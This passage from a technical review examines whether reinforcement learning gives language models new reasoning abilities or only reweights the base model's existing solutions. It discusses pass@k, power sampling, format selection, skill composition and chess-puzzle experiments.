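| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

The model got better at solving problems on the first attempt, while the set of problems it could solve at all shrank. The one exception is MATH-500 after 150 steps, where the trained model solved five more problems than the base model.

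Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k, so pass@k can show when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

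Another of their tests measures the perplexity of the solutions, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is low when a model assigns the text a high probability. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the likelier half of the base model's own responses. This suggests that the trained model writes the way the base model already does. But an average over tokens can hide a decisive change. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

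### What pass@k can and cannot show

For any k, pass@k on a single problem rises with p, the chance that one sample is correct. A model's average pass@k curves from before and after training can therefore cross only if training raised p on some problems and lowered it on others.

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0.1%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 16% to 50%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%. Because the average combines gains and losses, a fall in pass@k shows that the model got worse on some problems but doesn't rule out gains on others.

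Large gains can also barely show up in pass@256. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in 10,000, pass@256 is still only 2.5%. Lists of solved problems are noisy too. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 256 samples, so the single newly solved programming problem could be luck.

Guessing causes the opposite error. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed the 12 problems, out of 30, that the base model could sometimes guess without working them out, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest school problems in GSM8K. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 of these, and on 24 of the 25 at least one solution had valid reasoning.

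Developers also use pass@k to choose base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open model, recommends pass@k with many samples for hard problems, because base models often make formatting errors and succeed only occasionally. Developers can use pass@k this way without assuming that it marks the limit of what training can achieve.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

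If training only selects among the base model's responses, some of that selection should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew responses from the power distribution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its base probability raised to a power α. At α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Unlike the tilted distribution, the power distribution does not depend on a reward. Sampling from it helps only if correct responses tend to be more likely than wrong ones.

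Lowering the sampling temperature is a cruder way to favour likely responses, because it sharpens each token choice separately, while the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete responses. Suppose opening A leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, and opening B leads to three solutions with probabilities of 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and B a weight of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so it favours A. Sharpening only the first token choice gives A a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and B a weight of (3 × 0.2)², or 0.36, so it favours B.

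Computing this distribution exactly would require adding up the weights of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. The algorithm keeps each rewrite with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new and old versions' weights. After ten attempts, the model adds the next block. On MATH-500, this takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

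They compared the method with GRPO trained on mathematics problems, and got these accuracies:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
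| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On the two Qwen models, power sampling produced about 86% of GRPO's gain in mathematics, and low temperature alone produced more than half. Much of that gain therefore requires no information about which answers are correct, which is consistent with Qwen models improving when trained on random rewards. Power sampling's better results than GRPO on Phi are weaker evidence, because GRPO hardly improved that model in mathematics and made its programming worse.

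On MATH-500, power sampling matched the base model's pass@k at large k, while GRPO levelled off below it. A method can therefore improve first-attempt accuracy without losing the rarer solutions. A useful comparison would be a majority vote over nine ordinary samples, which would use about as much compute as power sampling.

### Which pretrained format comes to dominate

The developers of most open models keep their pretraining data secret, so researchers can't check which solutions the data contained before reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Their data included three sets of worked mathematics problems with recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are program code in two different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are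 prose.

They then trained the models on GSM8K, mostly with PPO. A small model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems, and most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. With a stronger KL penalty, the model kept some prose solutions and reached a similar accuracy on the first attempt, and its pass@64 didn't fall.

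The format that dominated after training was usually the most accurate one, even if it was not the most common at first. One small model started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and ended up using TinyGSM's. The plain gradient can explain this if we treat each format as a single action. If the remaining 10% of answers are all wrong, TinyGSM's logit grows faster when its accuracy is more than 1.09 times that of the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

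However, a second small model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, did not follow this rule. It began with similar proportions, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and became less accurate. Zhao and colleagues consider this a failure of reinforcement learning. The fixed-action model does not include changes in a format's accuracy during training, and the extra pretraining may have affected those changes.

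The 1-billion-parameter model instead came to prefer prose, initially its least common format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model can calculate reliably in prose, while a smaller one needs the simpler code. They also pretrained a small model on TinyGSM alone, and it too improved under PPO. Since that model had seen only one format, selection among formats cannot be the only source of gains.

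### Learning to combine skills

Researchers who think that reinforcement learning adds abilities often study composition, in which a model must use several known skills in one solution. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made sure that a model knew the individual skills before using reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them. Their released data include reinforcement-learning problems at composition depths 1 and 2 and a test set at depth 8.

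Yuan et al. report that the model's ability to combine skills carried over to a second task in which it had never practised combinations, provided it already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. In a comment posted with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the researchers add that the trained model's advantage in pass@k may shrink on easy problems but widens greatly on hard ones, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

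Compounding errors may explain how both results can be right. Suppose a base model carries out each step of a composition correctly 30% of the time. It solves 9% of two-step problems, which gives training enough correct answers to reward, but only 0.0066% of eight-step problems, or one in about 15,000 samples. If practice on two-step problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves 66% of eight-step problems. Pass@256 on those problems rises from 1.7% to nearly 100%, although the base model could already do each step fairly often.

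Several other experiments suggest that a model has to practise some combinations to get this benefit. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy on problems that needed a different kind of strategy stayed near zero. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the second needed the answer to the first. This raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks.

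How well a model combines skills depends on the form of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and use tree shapes that were not in the training data. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first, and remained unreliable on long calculations that branched to the right.

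### Problems the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for new abilities more directly in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They built DELTA, a collection of families of synthetic programming problems, and tested whether reinforcement learning could solve a family on which the pretrained model fails in every one of many attempts. On some families, a long period of failure ended in a sudden rise in success, which they call grokking, while on others training failed completely. In a post about the work, Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely".

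A reader's notes on the work, also titled *RL Grokking Recipe*, describe a two-phase reward schedule. The model first gets partial credit for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program, and later is rewarded only for complete success. As in the prior-manipulation experiments of Clay and colleagues, partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it has ever fully succeeded, so the method's success doesn't contradict the limits on pass-or-fail training.

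The plain gradient produces the same sudden rise when a response is just rare at first, so the rise alone is not evidence of discovery. Complete failure beforehand is better evidence, but its strength depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3/n, or 2.3% for 128 attempts. Failures across many problems in a family allow a tighter bound on the family's average success rate.

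Longer training is another proposed way to add abilities. ProRL claims that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", and other researchers cite it as the main exception to the selection view. Length alone can't explain that result, since pass@256 fell steadily between steps 150 and 450 in the run by Yue and colleagues. ProRL also trained on a mixture of tasks, and its resets of the reference policy may have helped prevent coverage collapse.

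A teacher can supply solutions that the model never finds. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to twenty problems, ten that it had barely solved and ten that it had narrowly failed to solve. Next they trained it with GRPO on a wider set, and they repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is one way to get past the limit, but it doesn't show that reward alone can do so, because the method adds a teacher's reasoning.

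### Teaching a model one strategy or two

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether reward could produce a strategy that fine-tuning had left out. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model could not rely on familiar sums. In an evaluation problem, the model must compute the result of a series of operations on a given starting number. In an inversion problem, it must find the starting number from the operations and the result.

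There are two ways to solve either kind. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation but requires carrying an unknown x through an inversion problem. Backward reasoning starts from the last operation and undoes each one, which is easy for inversion and awkward for evaluation. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or an even mixture, using problems with two to five operations. All three copies got about 80% of such problems right. The researchers then applied GRPO, either to more problems of the same length or to problems with six to nine operations. The accuracies on the longer problems were:

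| Strategy taught | Problem type | Before GRPO | After GRPO on short problems | After GRPO on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

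After GRPO on long problems, the model taught both strategies answered at least 95% of problems correctly overall. Neither the forward model nor the backward model developed the strategy it had not been taught. They stalled at about 60% and 50%, respectively, because each still failed on the type of problem its own strategy did not suit.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish two processes in these results. In strategy selection, which took only about 40 steps, the model learns which of its strategies to use for which problem. In strategy improvement, the model gets better at carrying out a strategy. Improvement was slower and happened only when the reinforcement-learning problems were harder than the fine-tuning ones, but it could be large. For example, the backward model rose from 39% to 96% on inversion problems.

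The model kept both strategies because each was rewarded on different training problems, whereas training in *Echo Chamber* settled on one. When the researchers raised the share of evaluation problems to 75% or 90%, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. An increase in a habit such as backtracking during training may therefore reflect the mixture of problems rather than a general preference for that habit.

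The failures also show that pass@k can be misleading when there are few possible answers. Here there are only 11, so a random guess is right 9% of the time, and the models scored about that on the problems they could not solve. A random guesser would find the right answer within 64 attempts 99.8% of the time. It would therefore score almost perfectly on pass@64, even though it has no strategy for reward to strengthen.

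In a further experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues joined problems into chains and trained on chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning worked well when the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains. Without such data, the model didn't improve, even though it knew how to solve each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The difference may be that Yuan and colleagues included training problems at level 2, which a model with no practice at composition is more likely to solve by chance.

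The experiment does not prove that reward can never produce a missing strategy. The runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, and the researchers did not make the initial probability of the other strategy exactly zero. They say perhaps the most important question their work leaves open is how training might move beyond existing strategies.

### Rare moves in chess

The probabilities are easier to examine in chess, because each position has few legal moves and a program can check which is best. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

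They ran reinforcement learning from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and fitted the accuracy R on puzzles of intermediate difficulty with

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log10 C − log10 C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The first term is the accuracy at a reference amount of computation, C_ref. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

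Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at 10^16 operations and −0.99 at 10^20. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the number of tokens. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. The law applies only until accuracy levels off, since a fixed gain for every tenfold increase would eventually take accuracy above 100%.

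The split of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning that gave the best first-attempt accuracy depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed during reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often raised it further.

The law measures how much the result depends on the base model, but both sides of the dispute would expect that dependence, since a better-pretrained model has more good moves to select from and better skills to combine. The changes in individual positions are more informative. Shen and colleagues first tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpened the fine-tuned policy, as in the power distribution of Karan and Du. If it did, one exponent α should fit every position. The fit was only moderate, and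 the best exponent varied widely between positions. This rules out uniform sharpening but not reweighting by reward, which favours correct moves instead of likely ones.

They then sorted the changes into categories. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. Harder puzzles had more of what they call tail discovery, in which training raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three. But they also had more wrong-mode amplification, in which the correct move stayed outside the top three and the model's most likely wrong move became more probable. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 stayed flat.

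A move with a probability just below 5% still appears about once in 20 samples, so it is not really absent. But a long solution that needs several such moves can be very rare. If three moves in a row each have a probability of 4%, the model finds all three about once in 15,600 attempts.

None of the test positions appeared in the training puzzles, so the tilted distribution for a single prompt cannot explain either change, just as it could not explain the Alice and Bob experiment. Wrong-mode amplification is especially hard to explain one puzzle at a time because, under the plain gradient with a pass-or-fail reward, training on a puzzle always lowers the probability of its most likely wrong move. Both changes must come from training on other puzzles, which changes the weights that all puzzles share.

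### What would count as new

Part of the dispute is about the word "new". If a response is new only when the base model gives it zero probability, then nothing a trained model writes is new, because a softmax gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Any useful definition therefore has to set a probability threshold above zero.

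The same change can count as a new ability or as reweighting, depending on that threshold. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to 90%. The base model would almost always fail in 256 attempts, so the ability looks new. But the tilted distribution with a KL penalty of β = 0.09 produces nearly the same change by reweighting alone.

For someone who uses the model, a sensible threshold is the number of samples they can practically generate and check. To decide whether reweighting explains a training run, a better threshold is the number of samples drawn during the run. If that number multiplied by the base model's success rate is far below 1, the base model would probably never have produced a correct response for the reward to select. Success must then have come from training on other problems, from partial credit, or from gradual improvement in the individual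 steps.

In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, each training problem received about 230 responses (450 steps of 128 prompts with eight responses each, spread over 2,000 problems). This is close to the 256 attempts they chose to give the base model. Problems that the base model fails at 256 attempts are therefore mostly ones on which the run had little chance of producing a success. Solving them would require transfer from other problems, and in that run the gains from transfer did not make up for the losses.

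Showing that a success rate is below 1 in 230 takes about 700 failed attempts, and ruling out even one success in the run's 460,000 responses would take about 1.4 million. Showing that the base model could already solve a problem can take less computation. By the identity that Shenfeld and colleagues used, if the trained model's correct responses to a problem have a KL divergence of D nats from the base model, the base model's success rate is at least exp(−D). A divergence of 5 nats guarantees a rate of at least 0.67%, which puts the ability within the base model's reach, but 20 nats guarantees only two in a billion, which is too low to settle whether the base model had the ability.

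The experiments on composition more easily meet a threshold for new abilities based on complete solutions than one based on individual steps. Even if the base model often gets each step right, a correct eight-step solution can be far too rare for it to produce. In that case, reweighting complete responses cannot explain the gain, but reweighting the choices within them can, provided that practice on short problems carries over to long ones. Testing the stronger claim that reward produced a strategy with no precedent in the earlier training data requires control over that data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning data in their experiment, and the missing strategy never appeared.
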